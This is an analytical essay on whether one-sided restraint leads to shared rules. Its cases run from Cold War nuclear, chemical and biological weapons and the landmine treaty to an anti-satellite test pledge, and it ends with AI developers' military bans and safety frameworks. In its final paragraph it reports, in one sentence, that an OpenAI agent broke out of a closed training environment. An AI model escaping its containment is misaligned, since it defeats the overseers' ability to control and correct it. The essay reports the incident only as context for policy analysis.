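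Because of 1961, American officials were suspicious when Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, declared another pause in nuclear testing from 6 August 1985. Jack Matlock, later the ambassador to Moscow, recalled that many in Ronald Reagan's administration were determined "never to be taken in again". Gorbachev renewed the pause several times, and it lasted 19 months. The United States carried out more than 20 tests in that period, and the Soviet Union resumed testing after an American test in February 1987.

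The suspicion had some basis. The United States was still modernising its nuclear forces, while the Soviet Union was nearing the end of its own programme. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests", so a mutual pause would have frozen their advantage. American officials also thought Gorbachev wanted to obstruct the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for defences against missiles. A Soviet paper written before the 1986 Reykjavik summit partly supports this view, since it noted that limits on testing could hold back American directed-energy weapons, such as lasers.

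Gorbachev's announcement made things worse because he wrote to Reagan privately on 28 July and went public the next day, which looked like a stunt in Washington. The Americans similarly rushed out an invitation for Soviet experts to measure a test in Nevada so that they could announce it before Gorbachev spoke, and the Soviet news agency TASS dismissed it as a distraction.

More tactful diplomacy would probably not have brought a joint pause in nuclear testing. In December 1985 Reagan concluded that the United States would have to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for its security. That reason applied whether or not Gorbachev was sincere.

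Gorbachev's pause still had effects. Experts from the two sides met six times in Geneva between July 1986 and July 1987, and in 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. Those measurements helped bring two 1970s treaties limiting the size of underground explosions into force in 1990. Bidgood and Revill think the pause helped revive the subject. It wasn't the only cause, because Reagan had proposed in September 1984, almost a year before the pause began, that each side visit the other's test site.

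Gorbachev declared another one-year pause in testing in October 1991, with a clearer result. According to the physicist Frank von Hippel, the pause prompted members of both American parties to introduce a bill to halt testing. President George H. W. Bush signed a halt into law a year later, and the United States had still not resumed testing as of Bidgood and Revill's 2026 study. Defenders of developer limits hope for this kind of indirect effect, in which restraint persuades a legislature even though it failed to persuade a president.

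### The nuclear cuts of 1991

On 27 September 1991 Bush announced that the United States would scrap all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove such weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. He also took bombers off alert and cancelled several missile programmes. He promised to do this whether or not the Soviet Union responded, though he listed the steps he hoped it would take. Political scientists call these measures the presidential nuclear initiatives.

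Bush worried more about a collapsing Soviet Union than a strong one. In August, hard-liners had held Gorbachev captive for three days in a failed coup, and Bush wanted Moscow to gather its scattered warheads into safe storage. He needed a quick response, and the treaty the two countries had signed in July to cut long-range weapons had taken about a decade to negotiate.

Gorbachev replied on 5 October, promising to destroy nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and the warheads of short-range missiles, remove nuclear weapons from surface ships and take 503 long-range missiles off alert. Bush announced a second round of cuts in January 1992, and Yeltsin answered the next day. The exchange resembled the graduated steps that Osgood had proposed in the 1960s, except that Bush's first step was large.

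Bush prepared the Soviets for his announcement better than Gorbachev had prepared the Americans for his in 1985. An American diplomat briefed Gorbachev on the day of the announcement, and Bush then telephoned him before going on television. Even so, according to Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev, many senior Soviet officials doubted that the offer was genuine. The economic crisis may have helped persuade them, and a Soviet official estimated that the cuts would save about 11 billion roubles.

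Neither side turned these cuts into a treaty. No inspectors checked them, Moscow didn't adopt everything Bush had suggested, and Washington has since accused Russia of failing to keep all its pledges. No binding limit covers short-range nuclear weapons today. But the two countries withdrew thousands of warheads within a few years, and the initiatives helped lead to cooperation on securing Russian nuclear material. A treaty still under negotiation when the Soviet Union dissolved in December would not have reduced the danger that worried Bush.

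### Eighteen years without new chemical weapons

Nixon's 1969 decision treated chemical weapons differently. He renounced their first use but kept the existing stock, which the government regarded as a deterrent, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Chemical weapons* (1985). The United States also stopped making chemical weapons that year. The halt lasted longer than any president planned, partly because Congress prolonged it. In 1974, for example, the House refused to fund a new type of nerve gas weapon.

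American advocates of rearmament saw the halt as a clear failure. *Deterring Chemical War*, an early-1980s paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that the halt was meant to help bring about a treaty, but that Moscow responded with an unprecedented build-up. *The Moral High Ground of Chemical Weapons Has Been a Loser*, published by the Association of the United States Army in 1986, called the halt "counterproductive" and said the Soviet Union would not give up its superiority unless the United States rebuilt its deterrent. Both organisations were campaigning for money for new weapons, so they had a reason to stress the Soviet lead.

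The gap in chemical weapons was real, but it looks smaller in the later figures than the campaigners suggested. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, Russia eventually declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and the United States about 28,000, though much of the American stock was ageing.

Congress approved some money for new chemical weapons in 1985, with conditions, and production started in December 1987. Also in 1987, the Soviet Union became much more open about its own chemical weapons. Gorbachev announced in the spring that it had stopped making them. Soviet officials showed foreign experts a secret site at Shikhany in October, and Soviet experts visited an American site in Utah in November, according to a Federation of American Scientists chronology. In December Moscow disclosed that its stockpile was about 50,000 tons and denounced the new American production, the Los Angeles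 Times reported in *Soviets Disclose Size of Chemical Arms Stockpile*.

In 1990 Bush and Gorbachev agreed to stop producing chemical weapons and begin destroying 80% of their stocks, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. The global ban opened for signature in January 1993.

The American halt didn't bring a matching Soviet halt for well over a decade. Supporters of rearmament can reasonably say that 18 years of holding back achieved less than the two years of preparing to build did, and the order of events fits that explanation. It also fits the explanation that Gorbachev was opening up across the whole of arms control in 1987 and would have done so over chemical weapons anyway. He signed a treaty that year abolishing a class of nuclear missiles and allowing inspectors onto Soviet bases. One episode can't show which explanation is right.

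### What makes a rival respond

Drawing on three cases, Bidgood and Revill advise a state that wants a response to tell its rival privately before telling the public, and to choose a step that gives something up and is hard to undo. The state should explain exactly what it will do and then visibly do it, whether or not the rival believes it. It should also act when both sides are at a similar stage in modernising their weapons. In 1985 the United States was still modernising while the Soviet Union was finishing, and Gorbachev got no matching pause. By 1991 both countries had largely finished, and Bush got a response within days.

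Timing also depends on trust. Bidgood and Revill conclude that a rival will read the signal correctly only if a fair amount of trust already exists, which is a problem for anyone hoping to use restraint to create trust from nothing. Bush and Gorbachev had known each other since 1985 and had just cooperated against Iraq after it invaded Kuwait. But Gorbachev had been almost unknown in Washington when he announced his pause.

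They offer their lessons as hypotheses and warn against generalising from three cases that all involve the United States and the Soviet Union. The warning is sound, because the cases differ in too many ways at once. Bush had a good relationship with Gorbachev, gave him notice, offered large cuts and faced a rival short of money. Any of these could explain the quick response. The two older cases don't do much to show whether private notice matters. Nixon gave no warning in 1969 and a treaty followed, although the Soviet Union was dishonest about it. Moscow got a matching pause in 1958 after announcing its own in public.

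Rabia Akhtar, in a contribution to the UNIDIR study, writes that India and Pakistan have each paused nuclear testing since 1998 without a treaty. The pauses have lasted through repeated crises, while both countries have continued to modernise their forces. Akhtar argues that such restraint may never lead to a negotiated agreement, but is useful because it gains time and makes a rival a little more predictable.

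### The sceptics' reply

Many American defence experts think it is a mistake to expect other states to return one-sided restraint. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Challenging the Arms Control Mythology* (2026) records a symposium the think tank held in September 2025. The moderator, former Pentagon official David Trachtenberg, listed the belief that others will follow if the United States shows restraint as one of arms control's "myths". The speakers didn't discuss the decisions of 1969, 1985 or 1991, but their arguments can be checked against those decisions.

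One-sided arms restraint is not, as a general rule, returned by the other side. The Soviet Union didn't follow the United States in giving up biological weapons or in ceasing to make chemical ones, and the United States didn't follow the Soviet Union in 1985. The 1991 initiatives are an exception. Bidgood and Revill rely on a history of them by Susan Koch, who later spoke at the symposium about cheating rather than the initiatives.

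Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, argued that Moscow offers limits when they would lock in its advantage. His examples include Soviet calls for a "nuclear freeze" after it had deployed a new generation of missiles. The test pauses of 1958 and 1985 fit this pattern well, because both began when the Soviet Union had less need to test than its rivals. But an offer that suits the side making it may still be worth accepting. Gorbachev also kept his own side from testing for 19 months after the Americans refused to stop, which he had little reason to do if he only wanted to trap them.

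A more recent case supports Ford better. The United States left a treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019, saying Russia had broken it. Russia then promised not to deploy such missiles unless the United States did. Ford says Russia had begun deploying one of them by early 2017, in which case the promise gave up nothing. Dmitry Stefanovich, writing in the UNIDIR study, denies that Russia deployed such missiles on any meaningful scale before it withdrew the promise in August 2025, and says the promise somewhat slowed the arms race in Europe. Without inspections, Western governments couldn't settle the matter to their satisfaction, and they mostly ignored the offer.

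The sceptics' argument is strongest on cheating. Koch reviewed four broken agreements and found that only one ended well, when the Soviet Union admitted that a radar at Krasnoyarsk violated a treaty and dismantled it. In the other three, the cheater cared more about its weapons than anyone else cared about the rules. Koch acknowledged that a sample of only violations is skewed, but added that agreements nobody has violated are rare. The Soviet biological weapons programme fits her account. Its managers badly wanted to keep it, while Western leaders in 1990 were also dealing with Gorbachev over German reunification.

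The risk of cheating is a stronger argument against treaties than against unilateral restraint, because a state that relies on a treaty is in danger if the other side cheats. The United States decided in 1969 that it was better off without biological weapons even if the Soviet Union kept them, so Soviet cheating didn't undermine its reasoning. The nuclear test pause that ended in 1961 was different, because the Americans would have kept testing if they had known that Moscow was about to resume.

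Michaela Dodge, who led the institute's study, argued more broadly that better relations lead to fewer weapons, not the other way around. The cuts of 1991 mostly support her claim, since they followed the end of the Cold War in Europe. There is a little evidence against it. The political scientist Alan Collins argued that Gorbachev began to wear down Western distrust by continuing his test pause despite American refusals. But Gorbachev was changing so much else that nobody can measure what the pause contributed.

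Eric Edelman, another former Pentagon official, made a related argument in a 2021 brief for CSBA, a Washington defence think tank. He drew on the strategist Colin Gray's view that the states most in need of arms control are the least able to agree on it, because the quarrels that make them arm also keep them from agreeing. Edelman added that Cold War agreements often ratified what each side's defence planners wanted to do for other reasons. If he is right, an act of restraint may not be the cause of a treaty that follows it.

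### Did anyone give up a weapon it wanted?

States are most willing to give up weapons they don't value, and to sign treaties against them, so restraint and treaties could appear together even if one never caused the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 20 kinds of weapon, ten with little military value and ten with a lot. The chance of a treaty is 80% for each low-value kind and 10% for each high-value kind, whether or not any state gives it up first. A state then gives up six low-value kinds and one high-value kind on its own. Treaties would follow for about 70% of the weapons it gave up and about 32% of the others. Restraint would seem to more than double the chance of a treaty, although in this example it has no effect.

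Nixon's decision of November 1969 comes close to a test because it covered two kinds of weapon on the same day, with the same rival in mind. His advisers saw little retaliatory value in biological weapons, which he gave up completely, but they thought chemical weapons useful as a deterrent, so he kept the stock. The treaty on biological weapons took less than two and a half years, while the one on chemical weapons took 23. The difference in the weapons' value explains this gap well. Other governments reasoned the same way, and American diplomats argued at the time that many states would be reluctant to give up their chemical arsenals without reliable assurance that others had done the same.

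The explanation is weaker for the Soviet Union. Moscow plainly valued biological weapons, since it was about to spend heavily on them. It could sign the treaty because there were no inspections and violating it was easy. A stricter treaty might have made Moscow comply, or Moscow might have refused to sign it.

The low value of the weapons was also partly a matter of judgement. By 1969, American tests on land and at sea had made the army much more confident that a large biological attack would work. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that Nixon ended the programme just when it had "finally reached fruition" after 25 years. But the weapons lacked a purpose, because the United States already had a nuclear arsenal that did the same job more reliably. Without that arsenal, Nixon might have decided differently.

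The low value of some of the weapons also played a part in the 1991 cuts. The US Navy already wanted to take nuclear missiles off its surface ships, and Bush's national security adviser thought one of the cancelled missiles "a terrible program". The Gulf War had just shown how much precise conventional weapons could do. Some of the cuts still met resistance, because Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, and his staff considered short-range nuclear weapons based abroad essential for reassuring allies. In 1985, by contrast, the Reagan administration refused to give up tests it considered necessary.

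Giving up a weapon of little military value can still be worthwhile. The warheads that Bush and Gorbachev withdrew might have been of little use in a war, but a thief or a rebel officer could have done great harm with one. A promise may also outlast the circumstances that made it easy. Within a decade of the 1972 treaty, genetic engineering had raised the possibility of far more effective biological weapons. By then the United States had converted its plants and ratified the treaty, and it kept to its renunciation despite having a military reason to reconsider. This is the best evidence in these cases that restraint can have an effect of its own, though the US nuclear arsenal still made biological weapons unnecessary.

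Fully autonomous weapons differ from the weapons of 1969 and 1991. Anthropic argues against supplying them because they are not yet reliable, which amounts to saying that their value is low for now. But the Pentagon and the Chinese military both expect military AI to improve and are buying it quickly, so neither is near the plateau at which Bidgood and Revill think restraint is most likely to bring a response.

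The Soviet Union accepted a ban on biological weapons in 1972, when those weapons did not yet work well, then tried to improve them with a new technology. It might seem easier to ban autonomous weapons early, while they are still unreliable, but a ban that governments could not verify through inspections would invite the same kind of violation.

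## Do rules adopted by willing states spread to unwilling ones?

The Cold War cases mostly involved two rivals watching each other. A rule can also spread among many states until the rival is one of the few that still reject it, and defenders of developer limits hope that early refusals by developers will start a similar process. The ban on anti-personnel landmines is a well-documented example of a rule spreading this way. In about five years, campaigners went from one country's export ban to a treaty with 122 signatures. Almost three decades later, five members that border Russia left the treaty.

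### The life cycle of a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, divided the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, emergence, committed campaigners called norm entrepreneurs persuade an initial group of governments. The Genevan banker Henry Dunant did this after witnessing the battle of Solferino in 1859, and his campaign led to the first Geneva Convention, which protects medics and the wounded. If enough governments join, a cascade follows, in which other states adopt the norm quickly, often without pressure at home, because their leaders want to win the approval of other governments and think well of themselves. In the third stage, internalisation, people stop arguing about the norm and follow it almost automatically.

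Norms rarely start spreading quickly before a third of all states have adopted them. Campaigners for women's suffrage needed more than 80 years, until 1930, to win over 20 states, about a third of the total at the time. About 48 more followed in the next 20 years. By May 1997, 60 states, again about a third, supported a ban on landmines, and twice as many signed the treaty that December.

Finnemore and Sikkink offered the one-third threshold as a tentative hypothesis because nobody had a theory of why norms reach a tipping point. It is based on norms that succeeded, so it can't show how many others reached a third of states and stalled. They added that some states are critical because the norm's purpose fails without them. For landmines, these were the countries that made or used the mines.

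A norm's content also seems to affect whether it spreads. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms spread more easily when they are clear and forbid bodily harm to innocent people, especially if the chain from cause to injury is short. A ban on landmines, which maim children, fits this description. A rule requiring "appropriate" human judgment over weapons also concerns bodily harm but is much less clear.

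### From an export ban to a treaty

The United States took one of the first steps in October 1992, when Congress imposed a one-year moratorium on exports of anti-personnel mines, which it later extended. That year, six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. France suspended its exports in 1993, and that December the UN General Assembly asked other exporters to do the same. In 1995 Belgium became the first country to ban the mines by law.

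Landmine talks among all the major military powers required consensus, and in 1996 they produced only modest new limits. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted 50 states in Ottawa and invited governments to return in fourteen months to sign a complete ban (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). Britain and France, which both produced mines, backed the treaty in mid-1997. The United States stayed out after failing to get an exception for the Korean peninsula.

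The Ottawa Convention took effect in March 1999. Members may not use, make, store or transfer anti-personnel mines under any circumstances. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields.

In *Reversing the Gun Sights*, his 1998 study of the campaign, Richard Price examined why so many governments gave up a weapon that armies everywhere treated as ordinary. He argued that campaigners had changed what governments took their interests to be. They publicised the injuries, built networks that reached officials in many countries, and linked mines to older rules against indiscriminate weapons. They also demanded that governments explain why they needed mines. This shifted the burden of proof from the weapon's critics to defence ministries, many of which could not show convincingly that mines were worth the harm.

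Military opinion made the treaty on anti-personnel mines easier to agree. A 1996 study for the International Committee of the Red Cross reviewed 26 conflicts and found little evidence that these mines had decided any of them. The treaty may therefore have moved quickly partly because the mines had modest military value, as with biological weapons in 1972.

### How states outside the treaty behaved

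The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but for a long time it acted much like a member. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that until 2024 it transferred no banned mines, made no new ones, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and gave more money than anyone else to clear them. China, India and Russia also announced restrictions on their mine exports.

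Production fell as well. More than 50 states once made anti-personnel mines. Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's annual report, lists 12 non-members that still make them or haven't promised not to, of which only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be active producers. Human Rights Watch (2024) described a "virtual end to transfers" of the mines.

Adam Bower's 2017 book *Norms Without the Great Powers* argues that treaties can work without the largest states. Its cases are the landmine ban and the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, both of which Bower argues changed expectations even among governments that rejected them. Finnemore and Sikkink saw a sign of this in 1998. American officials kept explaining why they needed mines in Korea, which they would hardly have done if they had seen nothing wrong with using them.

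Margarita Petrova goes further, arguing that a norm can take off because great powers oppose it, if campaigners and a group of leading states actively push for change. The Ottawa process is partly an example, since talks that needed the great powers' consent had produced so little.

But non-members showed the least restraint where they had the most use for mines. Russia has used them extensively in Ukraine since 2022, and Myanmar's army has used them every year since the Monitor began reporting in 1999. Iran and North Korea have laid them along their borders. The United States fought no war in these years that seemed to require them, but when its partner Ukraine needed them in late 2024, President Joe Biden sent them despite the export moratorium. In December 2025 Hegseth rescinded Biden's 2022 limits on where American forces could use mines, and let commanders decide when to lay types that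 deactivate themselves.

The treaty probably did more to restrict the trade in mines, but this did not end mine warfare. Armed groups that might once have bought factory-made mines now often build their own. According to Landmine Monitor, improvised mines killed or injured 2,077 people in 2024, compared with 1,540 for manufactured anti-personnel mines. Casualties from manufactured mines also tripled between 2020 and 2024.

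### Why five members left

Ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty in March 2025, and Finland's prime minister announced a plan to do the same on 1 April. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, followed by Finland's and Poland's early in 2026. They were the first withdrawals in the treaty's history, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) from MAG, a British-based mine clearance charity.

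The five governments cited the "security situation in our region", according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Helsinki Times' *Finland plans to exit landmine ban and raise defence budget* (2025) reported that Finland had joined the ban only in 2012 and that its government wanted mines back in its defence plans. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig*, a study by the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), attributes the change partly to politics in Finland and the United States and to Finland's population and economy. It concludes that the most important factor was a new assessment of Russian strategy and tactics, based on the war in Ukraine.

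Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the treaty doesn't let a state at war withdraw. In July 2025 it instead notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty, arguing that the war allowed this (UN News, 2025). Its foreign ministry said that Russia's mass use of mines had created an "asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". Critics of developer limits on military AI make the same complaint.

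The other members rejected the suspension at their meeting in December 2025, declaring that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". They expressed only "regret" about the five withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, said the text was too weak.

### Did the ban burden the exposed states?

For Finland, Poland and the Baltic states, the critics have a good case. Members of the mine ban treaty have generally kept their promises, with few known or alleged violations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Statement on compliance to the mine ban treaty intersessional meeting* (2026). Russia did not join the treaty and kept its mines. In the loss formula, v was high for a country with a long Russian border, and s was zero because a member may not acquire mines from any supplier.

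Much of Finland's loss from destroying its mines was time. The Moscow Times' Russian service, citing the Finnish broadcaster Yle, reported in October 2026 that Finland planned to buy a million anti-personnel mines by 2028 for about €100 million, roughly as many as it had destroyed after joining the treaty. The purchase costs only about 3% of the €3 billion increase in defence spending that the government announced on the same day as the withdrawal. But about three years will pass between that announcement and the last delivery, while the Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude. A state that loses an AI supplier can often turn to another that already has a model, but it needs factories to replace weapons it has destroyed.

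Finland fought no war while it was a member of the mine ban, so it has so far lost money and preparation to the ban, but no territory. The ban's value to Finland also changed with the threat. A government could have been right to judge mines unnecessary in 2012 and still have needed them in 2025.

Ukraine's case is harder to judge because it never gave up all its mines under the treaty. It missed its June 2010 deadline to destroy its stocks, received American mines in 2024 and may be producing its own. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) describes Ukraine's use of mines and Russia's scattering of them from drones. Landmine Monitor says the scale of Ukrainian use is unclear. The ban probably left Ukraine with fewer mines than it wanted at the start of the invasion, but outsiders can't tell how much difference that made.

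The exit rule means that a state at risk of attack must either leave before the attack, when leaving looks least justified, or violate the ban during one. American negotiators asked in 1997 for an easier way out in an emergency and were refused. A looser rule would have protected states like Ukraine, but it would also have let any member abandon the ban when it mattered most.

Exposure to Russia doesn't fully explain the withdrawals, since Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty. Norway's border is only about 200 kilometres long, though, against more than 1,300 for Finland, so mines may be less useful to it. Sweden has also stayed, and interprets the treaty strictly. FOI expects this to complicate cooperation with Finland, because the two countries' forces are closely linked and Swedish troops may not be able to take part in operations that rely on mines.

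The mine ban treaty's membership total doesn't show how unevenly its burden falls. Countries with no hostile neighbour gave up very little by signing, so the norm spread most easily among them. The five departures removed only 3% of its members, but they included most of the NATO members that border Russia. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, states that expect to fight a land war against a heavy user of mines are more critical to the norm than dozens of distant signatories.

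### How norms weaken

Finnemore and Sikkink said little about how norms lose support, which later researchers have tried to explain. Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn argued in 2012 that a norm can decay when some states break it and nobody punishes them, because others then see less reason to comply. The landmine ban shows some signs of this decay. Landmine Monitor calls the reaction of other members "relatively muted". Lithuania had already left the treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, in March 2025. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start producing mines, which would raise the number of producers on the Monitor's list from 12 to 15.

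Other signs point the opposite way. No sixth member has left, Lebanon has joined, and 162 states remain bound by the ban. The governments that left also gave public reasons and promised to keep protecting civilians, which suggests they still expected other states to disapprove.

Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann argued in 2020 that states can dispute how a norm applies without weakening it, but that disputes over whether it is right at all are more dangerous. Ukraine's claim to an exception for the length of a war is closer to a dispute over application. Finland and its neighbours reject the ban as a rule for their own defence, whether or not they are at war. On this view, the five lawful withdrawals may do the norm more harm than Ukraine's unlawful suspension.

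Military habits may matter as much as diplomacy. In a 1997 study, Jeffrey Legro compared three restraints that states promoted between the world wars, on unrestricted submarine attacks, bombing civilians and chemical weapons. Only the restraint on chemical weapons largely held in Europe during the Second World War. Legro found that the cultures of the armed forces explained the difference better than the strength of the norms did. Armies whose way of fighting did not include gas found reasons not to use it, while submarine crews had trained to sink ships. If he was right, a rule against autonomous weapons will be hard to maintain once armies have built their tactics around them, whatever their governments have signed.

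### A pledge on anti-satellite tests

The United States tried a narrower kind of restraint in space. In November 2021 a Russian missile destroyed an old Soviet satellite and left more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. In April 2022 Vice-President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the surface. She invited other states to make the same promise, but the American promise didn't depend on their doing so.

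Canada followed within weeks, and New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea did so before the end of the year. On 7 December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to adopt resolution 77/41, which calls on all states to make the commitment. Russia and China voted against it and India abstained. By the end of 2023, 37 states had made the pledge, including every member of the European Union.

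| | Anti-personnel mines | Destructive anti-satellite missile tests |
|---|---|---|
| Early American step | Export moratorium, 1992 | Pledge not to test, 2022 |
| States that committed | 122 signed in 1997, about two-thirds of all states | 37 by the end of 2023, about a fifth |
| Major powers that stayed out | United States, Russia, China, India | Russia, China, India |
| Legal force | Binding since 1999 | None |
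| What a state gives up | The weapon | Destructive tests of it |

This norm is far past Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold if we count votes, but well short of it if we count pledges. Pledges are the better measure, because voting for a recommendation commits a state to almost nothing. Even a pledge requires most states to give up little, since only the United States, Russia, China and India have destroyed satellites with missiles. Those four are the critical states, and three of them have not made the pledge.

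No state is known to have carried out such a test in the three years after the American pledge, but this is weak evidence that the norm works. China, the United States, India and Russia carried out four tests between 2007 and 2021, or about one every four years. If tests came at random at that rate, the chance of none in three years would be about 45% even without a pledge.

The United States also gave up less than it appeared to. It had already shown in 1985 and 2008 that it could hit a satellite, and it can keep its missiles and test them against empty points in space. It operates more satellites than anyone else, so it has the most to lose from debris. Russia and China objected that the pledge leaves existing weapons in place, and they prefer their own draft treaty against placing weapons in space. Their complaint resembles Reagan's objection to Gorbachev's pause in nuclear testing.

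Fifty-four space companies also endorsed the pledge. They had a clear interest in doing so, because a debris cloud can destroy a commercial satellite as easily as a military one. An AI developer that refuses military work, by contrast, loses a customer, while any benefits go mostly to others. The space companies' endorsement is therefore weaker evidence of a willingness to make sacrifices than such a refusal would be, although it may make the pledge harder for a future government to drop.

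Sarah Erickson argues in the UNIDIR study by Bidgood and Revill that further UN resolutions, regular reports and voluntary exchanges of information could make separate national pledges look more permanent. In 2025 Italy suggested making the commitment binding. A treaty would make it harder for a later American president to cancel the commitment, but it would not bind Russia or China unless they joined.

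Members would still risk much less under a binding test ban than they did under the landmine treaty. A member could keep its missiles, so it would not have to spend three years rebuilding a stockpile if a rival resumed testing. That makes it easier for a state that feels threatened to keep its promise, but also to abandon it.

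## Are developer limits turning into shared rules?

AI companies have limited military uses of their technology since at least 2018, when Google published its ban on weapons work. That is long enough to roughly test two rival predictions. If early limits make it easier to agree on shared rules, we would expect competitors to copy the limits, governments to cite them when writing rules, and those rules to get firmer. If limits make agreement harder, we would expect companies to drop them, citing a rival's lack of restraint, and governments to become less willing to commit themselves.

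Both predictions are hard to test. A company that wants defence contracts can blame its rivals whether or not they influenced its decision, and a treaty can fail for reasons unrelated to any company. The order of events is often better evidence than the reasons people gave.

### How the military bans came and went

At the end of 2023, most of the leading American developers (Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic) had bans on some military or weapons work. Each company may have been protecting its own reputation rather than copying the others. Three of the four loosened their rules within 13 months.

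OpenAI was the first to loosen its limits. In January 2024 it removed a ban on "military and warfare" applications from its usage policy but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or hurt people. It said that it wanted clearer rules and that some national security work suited its mission, such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies in November 2024, days after Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had already used it. Google dropped its weapons ban in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

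These decisions fit the sceptics' prediction that companies will drop their limits, but the companies' reasons fit it less well. Google cited international rivalry and Meta acted after a report of leakage, but OpenAI mentioned neither. Demand explains all three decisions more simply, because the Pentagon wanted to buy from the companies and their bans were an obstacle.

In 2026 one limit began to spread again, in a weaker form. While Anthropic faced the Pentagon's ultimatum, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking their companies to refuse the same two uses. OpenAI's Pentagon contract limits both uses, but in looser terms than Anthropic wanted.

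### Clauses that loosen when competitors do less

Developers' safety policies have spread further than their military bans. In September 2023 Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, which required stronger safeguards once a model gained certain dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI published a similar framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), promised to publish such frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below their own thresholds. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish their frameworks, though it leaves much of the content to each developer.

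These frameworks cover catastrophic misuse and loss of control, not what armies may do. They are still useful evidence because two of the companies later revised theirs to take competitors into account.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI promised to check first that the risks really had changed, announce the adjustment, make sure it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

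Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar exception in a footnote, and the company went further in February 2026. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes the revised policy, under which Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead.

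The two clauses can give different results. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all reach a dangerous capability within a few weeks of each other, all with strong safeguards. OpenAI has no grounds to loosen its rules, because nobody has released a system without comparable protection. Anthropic no longer has a significant lead, so under the quoted wording it need not delay, even though its competitors are being careful. Each company also decides for itself whether its condition has been met.

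Conditional promises are defensible because, in the assurance game, restraint makes sense only if others are likely to hold back too, and a company that admits this is more believable than one promising to stop whatever happens. But these clauses only let a company do less when its competitors do less, whereas Osgood's plan had each side take bigger steps when the other responded. If several companies adopt them, the least careful developer can lower everyone's standards, although OpenAI's promise to stay more protective would slow the decline.

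Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told Axios that the companies created this problem themselves. In his view, the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

Anthropic revised this policy the same week it refused the Pentagon's demands. It loosened a limit that might have slowed its model development while it competed with every other developer, but kept two limits at the risk of losing one customer. Competition seems to put more pressure on limits that would slow a developer's own progress than on limits that rule out a particular use.

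### Proposals for a common ceiling

Within months, Anthropic was arguing for restraint that would also cover its competitors. On 4 June it published a report about AI systems that build their own successors. Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026) quotes the report's conclusion that a real slowdown would need well-resourced labs in several countries "agreeing to stop under the same conditions", with each able to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic conceded that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a lab that quietly carried on could take the lead. Goldstein, who writes for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objects that the company's analysis never mentions China. He doubts that Beijing would join, and thinks it is interested in safeguards largely as a way to blunt the American advantage.

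In September Anthropic's chief executive called for developers to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He nevertheless shares part of the critics' premise, arguing that abstaining from AI altogether may simply leave it to authoritarian powers. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Karpf was wary of letting the industry police itself, and pointed out that the company asking everyone to slow down was currently winning the race. By November Amodei had set out principles for legislation, and the voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The proposals had met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

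On 30 November, OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue that developers should have to show they have enough safeguards before passing each threshold. They want shared rules so that cautious labs are not left behind, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. In September, after one of its agents broke out of a closed training environment, OpenAI paused work on its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost" by its own account. Like the Pentagon, OpenAI complains that limits penalise whoever keeps them, but it wants to extend the limits to everyone instead of dropping them.

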